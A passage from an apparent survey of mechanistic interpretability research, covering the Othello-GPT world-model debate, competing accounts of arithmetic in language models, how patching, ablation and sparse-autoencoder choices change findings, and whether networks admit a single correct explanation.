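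A better test is whether a short rule generates the list. All 1,036 legal-move patterns follow from the rule that a move must trap a line of the opponent's discs. A network with an accurate detector for each pattern would be applying that rule exactly, as a full list of cases. The neurons come fairly close, though some patterns have no accurate detector.

The rule about A4, that any occupied neighbour probably belongs to the opponent, is different because it is a rule of thumb and not one of the rules of Othello. The network therefore seems more algorithmic in how it uses the board than in how it computes it. However, the group traced only a few of the rules for computing the board, and it could not exclude a single compact algorithm running alongside the local rules.

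### Does Othello-GPT have a world model?

Othello-GPT has become a standard example in the debate over whether predicting sequences can give a network a model of the world behind them. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling case. Others have since tested the idea without looking inside the network.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that legal predictions are weak evidence of a world model. They imagine a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, in which the players fill up the seven columns. A program that gives every column the same probability would choose a legal move more than 99% of the time without any information about the board.

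They propose two stricter tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same board, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, the model should allow, after each sequence, the continuations that are legal only on that board. Of Li's two models, the synthetic model did well on both tests and kept playing almost perfectly when the experimenters forced it into unusual moves. The championship model did badly. It usually allowed different continuations after two sequences that led to the same board, and it broke down immediately when forced into unusual moves.

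Vafa and colleagues present Othello as one of several domains in which world models are less coherent than they look. That is fair for the championship model, but the synthetic model, whose weights Nanda's team had analysed, passed Vafa's tests. There was already a sign of this difference in Li's results, where the nonlinear probe's best error was 9.4% on the championship model and 1.7% on the synthetic one.

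A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a model uses the board when it learns something new. They randomly labeled each board 0 or 1, trained the model further on a few examples, and checked its predictions for other games. A model that uses the board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 for this consistency, and an untrained one scored 0.708. For making different predictions for different boards, the trained transformer scored 0.624 and the untrained one scored 0.843.

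The trained models tended not to distinguish between boards that allow the same legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained some of the models to draw the board, the models often drew an incorrect board that still allowed the same legal moves. The team concludes that the models rely on heuristics and cites the bag-of-heuristics work on Othello and on arithmetic in support.

These networks were newly trained, though, and possibly much weaker. The paper gives their rate of legal top predictions as about 90% in one place and nearly 100% in another, while Li's synthetic model reached 99.99%. The question is also different, because a network can compute the board in its middle layers, use it to find the legal moves, and pass mainly those moves to its final layers. Further training might then build on the legal moves, even though the board plays a part in the original task.

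Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, reach the opposite conclusion. They trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, T5 and Mistral, and looked for a linear map from one model's final-layer activations to another's. The aligned activations were 69% to 97% similar, although they report accuracy of up to 99% in the abstract. They consider this much stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier work provided.

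It is hard to agree, because the models in this comparison had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on synthetic games still made illegal top predictions 27% to 38% of the time. Two models could also have similar activations because both tracked the number of moves played or the set of legal moves, rather than the board. Finally, the comparison doesn't include interventions, which were what made the 2022 and 2023 results persuasive.

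The studies mostly answer different questions about different networks:

| Question | Network | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can a linear probe read the board? | Li's synthetic model | Yes, with up to 99.6% accuracy |
| Does editing the board change the predictions? | Li's synthetic model | Yes, almost exactly as the rules require |
| Do two routes to one board lead to the same predictions? | Li's two models | Mostly in the synthetic model, seldom in the championship one |
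| Does the board guide the learning of new tasks? | New models of five designs | Only weakly |
| Do different models learn similar representations? | New models based on seven language models | Yes, but not necessarily of the board |

Only the championship result contradicts the broad claim that training on Othello games produces a coherent model of the board. Whether the synthetic model has a "world model" depends on whether the term means information the network uses or a basis for learning other things.

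### Three accounts of addition

Language models learn to add as a by-product of learning to predict text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin and colleagues (2024) attribute this ability to another bag of heuristics. In their account, individual neurons respond to simple numerical patterns and slightly raise the scores of answers that fit. The right answer scores highest because enough of these small increases add up.

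One of the team's examples is a neuron in layer 30, which they label as favouring the pattern 005 and results from 4 to 6. The ten number tokens it promotes most include "5", "05" and "005", but also "948", "891" and "349", which fit neither label. So even a neuron with a clear label can do a good deal that the label leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more orderly. They propose that models place numbers on a helix, a shape that combines circles with a straight line. Apart from scaling and rotation, a number $n$ becomes

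$$h(n)=\left(n,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_1},\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_2},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi n}{T_2},\ \dots\right)$$

where each $T$ is the period of one circle. On a circle with period 10, all numbers with the same last digit share a point. The model adds by combining the helices of the two numbers into the helix of their sum, much as the clock account has it for modular addition. For 47 + 38, the circle with period 10 turns 7 and 8 into 5, while the straight part gives the approximate size, about 85.

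*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's study of its own model Claude, describes two parallel pathways for arithmetic. One estimates the size of the answer and the other computes its last digit. If the estimate is in the eighties and the last digit is 5, the answer must be 85.

Anthropic has not released Claude's weights, so neither of the other teams could have tested its own account on Claude, and outsiders cannot check Anthropic's. Differences between Claude and another model would not show that one of the explanations was false.

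### Whether the accounts exclude each other

Two of the titles could hardly disagree more: one says that language models do arithmetic without algorithms, and the other names the algorithm. Yet both accounts could be true of identical weights, because rules about digits and waves on a circle are partly the same thing in different coordinates. A rule that responds only when a number ends in 5 equals a sum of waves:

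$$\frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9}\cos\frac{2\pi k(n-5)}{10}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } n \text{ ends in } 5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Apart from a constant, these waves have periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and 2. An analyst who examines single neurons may see a rule about last digits, while one who examines their combined activity may see circles. Rules about the approximate size of a number correspond to the straight part of the helix. Of Anthropic's two pathways, one matches the circle of period 10 and the other matches the straight part.

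The real disagreement between the accounts of addition is over how the neurons work together, which the accounts of permutations also left unexplained. The rules in a bag of heuristics need no particular arrangement as long as enough of them are right, whereas a clock-like mechanism needs neurons arranged so that their contributions add up to a wave with the right angle. Yip and colleagues found such an arrangement in many modular addition networks, where the neurons covered all directions roughly evenly. The same measurement on a language model's arithmetic neurons would be a fair test, with an even spread of directions favouring the clock-like account and a haphazard spread favouring the bag of heuristics.

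Even a uniform spread would not show that the network uses the clock formula, since pizza networks can also produce clock-like scores. Finding that the network represents the inputs and the answer as circles does not establish how it computes the answer from the inputs.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which studies Llama, is the closest thing to a reconciliation so far. The researchers trained probes for waves of different periods on addition problems, then applied them to tasks about concepts that repeat, as the months do. The same circles appeared, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. When the researchers changed these features to encode another number, the model's answer changed to match, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on. The probes are therefore unlikely to have merely picked up a side effect of addition.

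The neurons involved in addition were also few, and the researchers could group them by period. This combines the sparse, specialised neurons of the heuristics account with the waves of the helix account. According to the paper, Llama handles cyclic concepts with ordinary base-10 addition, so the waves' periods come from the way people write numbers and not from the length of the cycle. But sorting neurons by period doesn't show whether their contributions combine precisely or just agree often enough.

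*Convergent Evolution* (2026) argues that different language models learn similar representations of numbers. If so, the three accounts are more likely to describe parts of the same mechanism, though models can use the same representation differently.

### How the two cases score

The groups that studied Othello overlap a good deal. Wattenberg co-wrote both of the main papers, and Nanda led the programme that produced both the bag-of-heuristics account and the unpublished SAE results. Vafa's teams tested the world model from outside, as did Yuan and Søgaard. These two groups share no authors with each other or with Li's or Nanda's team.

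For Othello:

| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The activations contain the state of the board | Confirmed on the same weights |
| Components | SAEs recover few of the individual board states | Confirmed by a separate group on different weights |
| Roles | The representation of the board is essentially nonlinear | Contradicted: it is linear for "mine" and "yours" |
| Roles | The board determines which moves the model predicts | Confirmed with a simpler intervention, and refined: shortcuts may help late in the game |
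| Algorithm | Work out the board, then the legal moves | Refined: local rules seem to do much of the work in both steps |
| Predictions | The model treats different routes to one board alike | Supported for the synthetic model, contradicted for the championship model |

For addition in language models:

| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | A small share of the neurons does much of the work | Supported by later work on Llama |
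| Roles | Neurons follow numerical rules, or waves of a few periods | Partly joined with a rival: the two descriptions overlap, and Llama's addition neurons fall into groups by period |
| Algorithm | A bag of heuristics, clock-like addition or parallel pathways | Open: the accounts are compatible in outline, but differ over how the parts combine |
| Predictions | Changing the number that the waves encode changes the answer | Supported in Llama, including on tasks other than plain addition |

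## How far the analyst's choice of method decides the result

The disputes over Othello and arithmetic arose partly because analysts looked for different variables. Other researchers have studied the effect of such choices by keeping a network's weights fixed and changing one decision at a time: the prompts, the corrupted input, the type of ablation, the score or the unit of analysis. Nearly all of these decisions affect which parts of the network seem important. It is less clear how often a different list of parts means a different mechanism.

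### The corrupted prompt and the score

Early papers made the corrupted prompt for activation patching either by replacing the key word with a similar one, such as "Eiffel Tower" with "Colosseum", or by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the key word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared the two methods.

Earlier researchers had used noise to find where GPT-2 XL recalls facts such as a landmark's location, and had pointed to MLPs in the early-middle layers. Zhang and Nanda saw the same peak in the MLPs' effect, around layer 16, when they used noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped words instead. The peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words, depending on how many layers they patched together.

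They then looked for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small by corrupting the second mention of the subject. They counted a head as found if patching it changed the probability of the right name by an amount more than two standard deviations from the average. Leaving aside the "fuzzy" heads, the results were:

| Class | Heads in the circuit | Found with a swapped name | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
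| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate-token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Each method found a different set of six of the 13 heads. All of these heads belong to the published circuit, so the methods revealed different parts of one explanation rather than rival explanations. When Zhang and Nanda instead corrupted the other two names in the sentence, almost every variant found all three name movers. Patching traces the effects of whatever differs between the two prompts, and the first experiment had not changed those names.

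The choice of score also affects which heads an experiment finds. After the swap, the model gave the right name a probability of only 0.03. Probabilities cannot be negative, so a head could lower this one by at most 0.03. One of the negative name movers had an effect of −0.022, just short of the cutoff of −0.027, so the experiment missed it. The logit difference has no such floor, and using it revealed both heads. Lan and colleagues warn more generally that switching between logits and probabilities can change the ranking of components.

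Some of these choices are better than others. Noise may push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use. The name movers usually give 58% of their attention to the right name, but with noise they give 26% to one name and 21% to the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads brought the model's preference back completely after a swap, but only about halfway after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swapping words and measuring the logit difference, though they don't dismiss results obtained with noise. In some arithmetic tasks, the swap gave the sharper peak.

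### Which examples go into the average

Patching every connection separately is slow, so many recent studies use gradients to estimate all the effects at once. A leading method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), averages each connection's estimated effect over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), whose team had found incompatible explanations in tiny networks, examined how stable this procedure is. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample, like an opinion poll result. The team studied GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: IOI, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. To measure sampling error, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts, with repeats allowed,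 and searched for a circuit in each. They defined the overlap of two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in at least one.

| Change to the prompts | Mean overlap | Inputs on which circuit and model disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from the same dataset | 0.561 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased | 0.799 | 15% |

Oddly, drawing a new sample of prompts changed the circuits more than rewording the prompts did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the team did not reword the verb-agreement prompts.

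Some of this variation is real. When the team used patching to measure exact effects in GPT-2 small, a typical connection's effect varied between prompts by about half its average. The faster gradient estimates added noise that often pushed the variation above the average.

The team also tried seven versions of the method on one of the Llama models and compared each circuit with the most typical of the seven. The overlap fell as low as 0.086 for the years and 0.071 for IOI, but stayed above 0.5 for verb agreement. The circuits had only 3 to 33 connections, so even a small difference could lower the overlap considerably. If two circuits have seven connections each and differ in one, they share six of eight distinct connections, an overlap of 0.75. This is already below 0.8, which the team tentatively suggests as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. The IOI circuits also disagreed with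 the full model on at least 69% of inputs, so few of them were serious candidates for an explanation. The experiment shows that careless use of these methods can produce very different circuits, but it doesn't show how much two good circuits would differ.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, show that a better estimate removes some of the instability. (This is Frank Wu, not the Wilson Wu or Zhengxuan Wu of earlier cases.) EAP-IG moves from the corrupted input to the normal one in $K$ small steps and scores an activation $a$ by

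$$\frac{a^K-a^0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)$$

where $a^k$ is the activation at step $k$, $x^k$ is the input at that step, and the derivative measures how sensitive the output score $M$ is to the activation. Every step counts equally, even if the activation makes its whole jump in one of them. The team's own method, CEAP, weights each step by how much the activation changed:

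$$\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\frac{\partial M}{\partial a}(x^k)\,\big(a^{k+1}-a^k\big)$$

Wu and colleagues took four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task. Across these samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, and the two methods' circuits were similarly faithful.

Better estimates did not remove the effect of wording. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, the prompts fell into two groups according to their sentence template. Circuits had a lot in common within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Méloux's milder result for paraphrases need not conflict with this, because an average over many prompts can be stable even if individual prompts use different connections.

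Since nobody can test every template, Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find. They had hoped that sparse networks, which have few nonzero weights, might reuse one circuit for all templates. Circuits for different templates did overlap more in sparser networks, but so did circuits for unrelated tasks. The networks may therefore have been reusing the same parts for everything.

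### Different connections with the same effect

Two circuits with low overlap have different parts but may still work the same way. Makou and colleagues studied copying in Pythia models, using tokens from four frequency bands and a mixed control, and tested whether the circuits for these token sets worked differently. The circuit common to all five sets was incomplete. They added the connections that the search had selected for only one band, then measured how much accuracy improved on that band and on the other token sets. If the added connections were specialised, they would help mainly on their own band.

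The circuits were not very specialised. In the largest model, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points elsewhere, so 97% of the benefit transferred. In the smallest model 81% transferred, and the other three models fell between those values. The broader core, which contains every connection that appeared in at least three of the five sets, recovers nearly all of the circuits' performance in the four larger models.

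In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of a band's connections turned up in all three runs of the search, each with newly sampled tokens. But a circuit from one run had 99.0% to 101.7% of its original accuracy on the test data from another, so the search often found one of several interchangeable routes. Slightly raising or lowering the threshold for discarding connections made the circuits two or three times smaller or larger, but changed the percentage of accuracy retained on another run's data by at most 5.5 points.

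The same approach gave 94% to 99% transfer on verb agreement. Wu's templates also involve verb agreement, but they vary the form of the sentence instead of how common its words are, and a different form might require a different mechanism. Wu and colleagues mention one prompt where they patched a circuit from another prompt to encourage a plural verb, but it encouraged a singular one instead. A systematic transfer test between their two groups would show whether this was an isolated failure.

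Researchers also choose what to leave running when they test a circuit. They can keep only the selected connections, or keep everything that the selected components send out. The accuracy of the common core was 22 percentage points higher under the second test in the smallest model, and 85 points higher in the largest. The second test can make an incomplete circuit look almost perfect because it includes connections that the search had rejected.

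### What goes in place of a removed activation

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives a simple example of two ablations producing opposite answers. Yavuz asked the small language model Qwen3-0.6B ten two-option questions about capital cities and, for each question, selected the 12 neurons whose removal seemed to matter most.

Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right option by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing neurons selected on these questions also had a similar effect on ten new questions. These results met the usual standards, but when Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with their values from a different capital question, the preference hardly changed.

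The neurons' activity was nearly the same for every question, with a typical size of 2.53 and a typical deviation from its average of only 0.12. Later layers apparently rely on this steady signal, so removing it does damage, but replacing it with the same signal from another question does not. An analyst who used zero ablation would correctly report that the neurons matter, while one who used resampling would correctly report that they carry no information about the particular capital. As a result, only the first analyst would describe a "capital-city circuit", and the second would find nothing.

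The two ablations sometimes give similar results. Yavuz also tested riddles that require two facts, including one about *The Lion King* whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Zero ablation selected a group of neurons in Qwen3-1.7B. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the intermediate one by 131% of its original size, and giving them values from another riddle reduced it by 137%, so the model preferred the intermediate answer in both cases. The neurons' activity differed enough between riddles for resampling to disrupt that activity.

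The type of ablation also affects how much specialisation the Pythia study finds. With resampling, band-specific connections helped their own band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. Makou and colleagues regard this as an artefact because it disappeared under zero ablation. But in the three largest models, the added connections gave almost no benefit on any band under zero ablation, so there was little left to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant, and transfer in the largest model fell to 66%. The mean-ablation results still support the main finding that most of the benefit is shared, but they weaken the case against any specialisation.

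### Features that depend on the seed

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) add another choice, because the analyst must first train a second network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed.

Each SAE feature has one direction for detecting something in the activations and another for writing it back. Paulo and Belrose matched the features of the two SAEs one to one, once using each kind of direction. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical directions. By this standard, SAEs with about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and SAEs with 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When the team trained nine SAEs for the Pythia model, about 35%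 of the features in any one had no match in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to fragments of words. A researcher who trained only that other SAE might never have found the citation feature. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

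Later teams have reported much higher consistency, partly because they measured something different. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one SAE had about a 75% chance of reappearing in another. Most features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. This team compared only the writing directions and used smaller SAEs and a different language model, so its 75% figure does not refute the earlier 30%.

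The team's more important finding is that removing unstable features harmed the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many to allow for their being rarer. Explanations of unstable features often mentioned fragments of words, while those of stable features more often mentioned phrases or grammatical roles. Taken together, the unstable features also occupied much the same region of activation space in every run, as if each run had divided the same region differently. These results are reassuring about the model's overall behaviour, but an average over ordinary text cannot show whether an unstable feature matters in a few rare cases.

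Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from features that had recurred across runs. These SAEs reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary ones. Their improved stability is partly a result of selecting features that had already recurred.

In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reach a consistency of 0.80 with TopK SAEs, which allow a fixed number of features to be active at once. They argue that researchers should make consistency a standard test. Their figure is the average similarity of matched features, not the share of features that match. If every matched pair had a similarity of 0.69, the consistency would be 0.69, but no feature would count as shared under Paulo and Belrose's rule.

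Training SAEs on more data also makes their features overlap more. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs for Gemma-2-2B with one trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the 500-million-token SAE, but only 2% of the features were the same. With 50 million tokens, the share rose to 29%. Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that another analyst's SAE would find the same features.

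| Study | Comparison | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Llama 3 8B | Features that match in both directions | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Two seeds, Pythia-160M | Features that match in both directions | 42% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | 96 seeds, GPT-2 | Chance that a feature's writing direction reappears | About 75% |
| Song and colleagues | Different seeds, TopK SAEs | Average similarity of matched features | 0.80 |
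| Ghosh and colleagues | 50 million against 500 million tokens, Gemma-2-2B | Features that match closely | 29% |

### When agreement comes from the tool

Using different ablations or SAEs can lead two teams to disagree without either being wrong, and sharing a tool can lead them to agree. For example, one group matched SAE features between neighbouring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. DeepMind's researchers later told Paulo and Belrose that they had started every SAE in the collection from the same seed, which may explain much of the similarity between layers.

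Makou and colleagues searched for circuits in Pythia models with ACDC, then repeated the analysis with EAP-IG. Comparing the two gives a rough idea of how much a shared tool contributes to the result.

| Model | Overlap of two ACDC circuits from the same band | Overlap of ACDC and EAP-IG circuits |
|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 160M | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 410M | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| 1B | 0.48 | 0.36 |
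| 1.4B | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Using the same tool raised the overlap by 0.1 to 0.2. That may overstate the tool's effect, because the EAP-IG circuits in this comparison performed poorly. In the larger models, even circuits from two runs of the same tool shared fewer than half their connections. Yet both tools led to the same conclusion about the mechanism, since neither tool's circuits had more than a small advantage on their own band.

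### Whether known answers narrow the spread

Researchers can rank these methods more easily when they know the right answer in advance, so InterpBench provides small transformers trained to contain known circuits. MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on a common set of tasks and models.

A good result on a benchmark does not always carry over to a new task. According to Makou and colleagues, EAP-IG had the best average performance on MIB, but on their copying task, its circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the accuracy of the four larger models. ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79% to 99%. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many connections to reproduce about half of those models' accuracy.

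A planted circuit also depends on a definition of what belongs in it. Miller's tests on compiled transformers showed that a search can miss part of a known circuit just because the reference circuit was defined using a different type of ablation. A benchmark can require a single definition, which would make results more alike but wouldn't show that the definition suits a real model.

An easier test is to plant two mechanisms in a network and check whether a method can tell them apart. Makou and colleagues did this with small transformers that had to either copy from the prompt or look up a memorised answer, depending on the prompt's first token. Seven of the ten networks learned both rules, and in six of these a separate ablation test confirmed that the rules relied on different components. In those six, connections specific to one rule did not help with the other, whereas transfer between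 frequency bands was 81% to 97%. This makes the frequency result more credible, but the two planted rules were very different, and the method might have missed a subtler difference.

Song and colleagues tested SAEs on artificial activations generated from 16 known features, with three active at a time. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for standard SAEs. But in a language model, Paulo and Belrose had found that standard SAEs were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs. Song and colleagues had set their TopK SAE to the true number of features and the true number active at once, whereas both numbers are unknown for a language model.

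## Whether a network has a single correct explanation

Better methods will not make analysts agree if a network has several equally good explanations. Exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues suggest that tiny networks usually have several. How much this matters depends on whether the explanations really conflict and whether larger networks also have more than one.

### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

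Their simplest example is a network trained on XOR ("exclusive or"). It receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer 1 if exactly one of them is 1. More than one algorithm can do this. One checks whether at least one input is 1 and whether they are not both 1, and answers 1 if both checks succeed. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and answers 1 if either check succeeds.

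| Inputs | Answer | At least one is 1 | Not both are 1 | Only the first is 1 | Only the second is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In their search for circuits, the "where" of an explanation, Méloux and colleagues scored each circuit $C$ by its circuit error, which is in essence the share of inputs $X$ on which it and the whole network $N$ give different answers:

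$$\text{circuit error}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[C(x)\neq N(x)\big]$$

In one small network, 85 circuits had no error. The team then listed the ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that together compute XOR. They found an average of 535.8 ways per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations of the network in total.

They also searched from the "what", testing ways of matching a candidate algorithm's steps to groups of neurons. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 1, so that the first algorithm in the table answers 0. If an experimenter replaces the result of its "not both" step with the result for the inputs 0 and 1, the algorithm answers 1 instead. The network should do the same when the experimenter overwrites the matching neurons with their values for 0 and 1. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps on which network and algorithm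 agree:

$$\text{IIA}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(b,s)}\mathbf{1}\big[N(b;\,h\leftarrow h(s))=A(b;\,v\leftarrow v(s))\big]$$

Here $b$ is the original input, $s$ is the input that supplies the replacement, $v$ is a step of the algorithm $A$, $h$ is the activity of the neurons matched to $v$, and $n$ is the number of swaps. The team tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to map them onto the network with perfect accuracy.

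Other networks gave similar results. As the team made the networks wider, the median number of valid explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for one kind of explanation and from 8 to 3,700 for the other. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping. The number of valid explanations fell when a network learned several tasks at once, up to four, presumably because it had less spare capacity. In part of a larger network that classifies digits, 3,209 circuits passed the test.

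### Rivals or relabelled variants

Counts like these can include explanations that differ only in wording. Suppose a neuron is active whenever at least one input is 1. An analyst who reads activity as "1" will call it an OR gate. Another who reads activity as "0" will call it a NOR gate, which detects that neither input is 1, and will adjust the interpretation of the next step to match. The two analysts do not disagree about anything in the network. Three such neurons allow eight sets of labels. Circuits can also be near-duplicates, since adding a connection that makes no difference usually leaves a perfect circuit perfect. The paper's list of 24 interpretations of one circuit, like any such list, may therefore contain fewer than 24 distinct explanations.

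But some of the possible explanations do conflict. After its first two checks, the first algorithm in the table no longer distinguishes the input (0, 1) from (1, 0), but it still distinguishes (0, 0) from (1, 1). The reverse is true of the second algorithm, so changing the labels cannot turn one into the other.

An invented network shows how both could pass the circuit test. It has four neurons:

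$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b),\quad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1),\quad h_3=\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b),\quad h_4=\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$$

The network outputs 1 if $h_1-2h_2+h_3+h_4$ is more than 0.5. The first two neurons carry out the first algorithm, and the last two carry out the second. Either pair gives the right answer on all four inputs when the other pair is set to zero, so both pairs have a circuit error of zero. One analyst could publish the first pair and another the second, and each would have found a real part of the network but would be wrong to call it *the* mechanism.

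Interchange interventions would expose this problem. Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, and an experimenter sets $h_1$ to the value it takes when both inputs are 0. Under the first algorithm, the answer should become 0, but $h_4$ keeps it at 1. This sort of redundancy therefore can't account for the 159 perfect mappings. Some of those mappings may still be compatible with one another, for example if one layer passes a result to the next and an intervention on either layer has the same effect.

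Preferring sparse explanations, which use as few parts as possible, does not help in the invented network because the two pairs are the same size, and it did not settle the XOR experiments either. Méloux and colleagues consider a stricter form of causal abstraction more promising. Causal abstraction, the theory behind the interchange test, treats an algorithm as a correct description of a network if the two respond alike to matching interventions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that exact agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. The standard remedy is to divide the network's variables into groups, one for each variable of the algorithm, but the definition also allows a leftover group that matches nothing. If analysts also had to explain the leftovers, as Méloux and colleagues suggest,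 someone who had found only the first pair in the invented network would have to say what $h_3$ and $h_4$ do, and would discover the second algorithm. The correct explanation would be that the network runs both algorithms. In a large model, though, explaining every leftover could take as long as explaining the whole model.

Two descriptions of a network at different levels can both be correct. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticises the idea that a network has one true decomposition, because biologists rarely find a single correct level of analysis for an organism. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend treating the choice of level as a hypothesis. If an explanation in terms of individual components changes between training runs and a more abstract one does not, that is evidence that the more abstract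 level is the better choice.

### From XOR to language models

XOR has only four possible inputs, so a wrong explanation can easily get all of them right. The networks were also much larger than the task requires. Language models handle a huge variety of text, which should rule out many explanations, but they are also far wider than the toy networks. In the toy networks, extra tasks reduced the number of explanations and extra width increased it. Nobody can tell from these results which effect would be larger in a model with billions of weights.

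Yavuz studied this question in real language models, using the *Lion King* riddle and other two-step riddles. For each riddle, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they take when the model answers only the first step. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba" instead of "Scar". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. For the *Lion King* riddle, the smallest subset with this effect had 4 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, 7 in Gemma-3-1B and 8 in Llama-3.2-1B.

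Across the three models, the full group of 12 neurons changed the preferred answer in 28 cases. In 17 of these, two non-overlapping subsets of the group each changed the answer on their own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident in its answer, compared with 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing the results for one model, and so calls the pattern exploratory.

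A simple explanation is that the neurons' combined effect was close to the sum of their individual effects, so any subset with a large enough total could change the answer. Changing a confident model's answer takes a larger total, which leaves fewer ways to split 12 neurons into two groups that are each strong enough. The experiment shows that a particular set of 12 neurons is seldom the only one that can change the answer. It does not show that different subsets carry out different algorithms, as the two pairs in the invented network do. Evidence from language models is mixed on that question. The copying circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia were largely interchangeable, while *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits were not.

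### Aligning any algorithm with any network

Anyone who starts from an algorithm also has to decide how freely to match its steps to the network. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method at the centre of the "illusion" dispute, uses a function called an alignment map to rewrite a layer's activations in new coordinates, then replaces the values of some coordinates and converts the result back. In DAS the map is a rotation, so each step of the algorithm has to correspond to one or more directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more complicated, nonlinear maps.

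Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that the test becomes meaningless if analysts may use any map. Given a network that does a task, and any algorithm for the same task, some map aligns the two perfectly. The proof rests on a few assumptions, which they consider mild. The most important are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart and that, for each possible answer, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it. Roughly, an unrestricted map can then identify the exact inputs, itself compute the answer the algorithm would give, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer.

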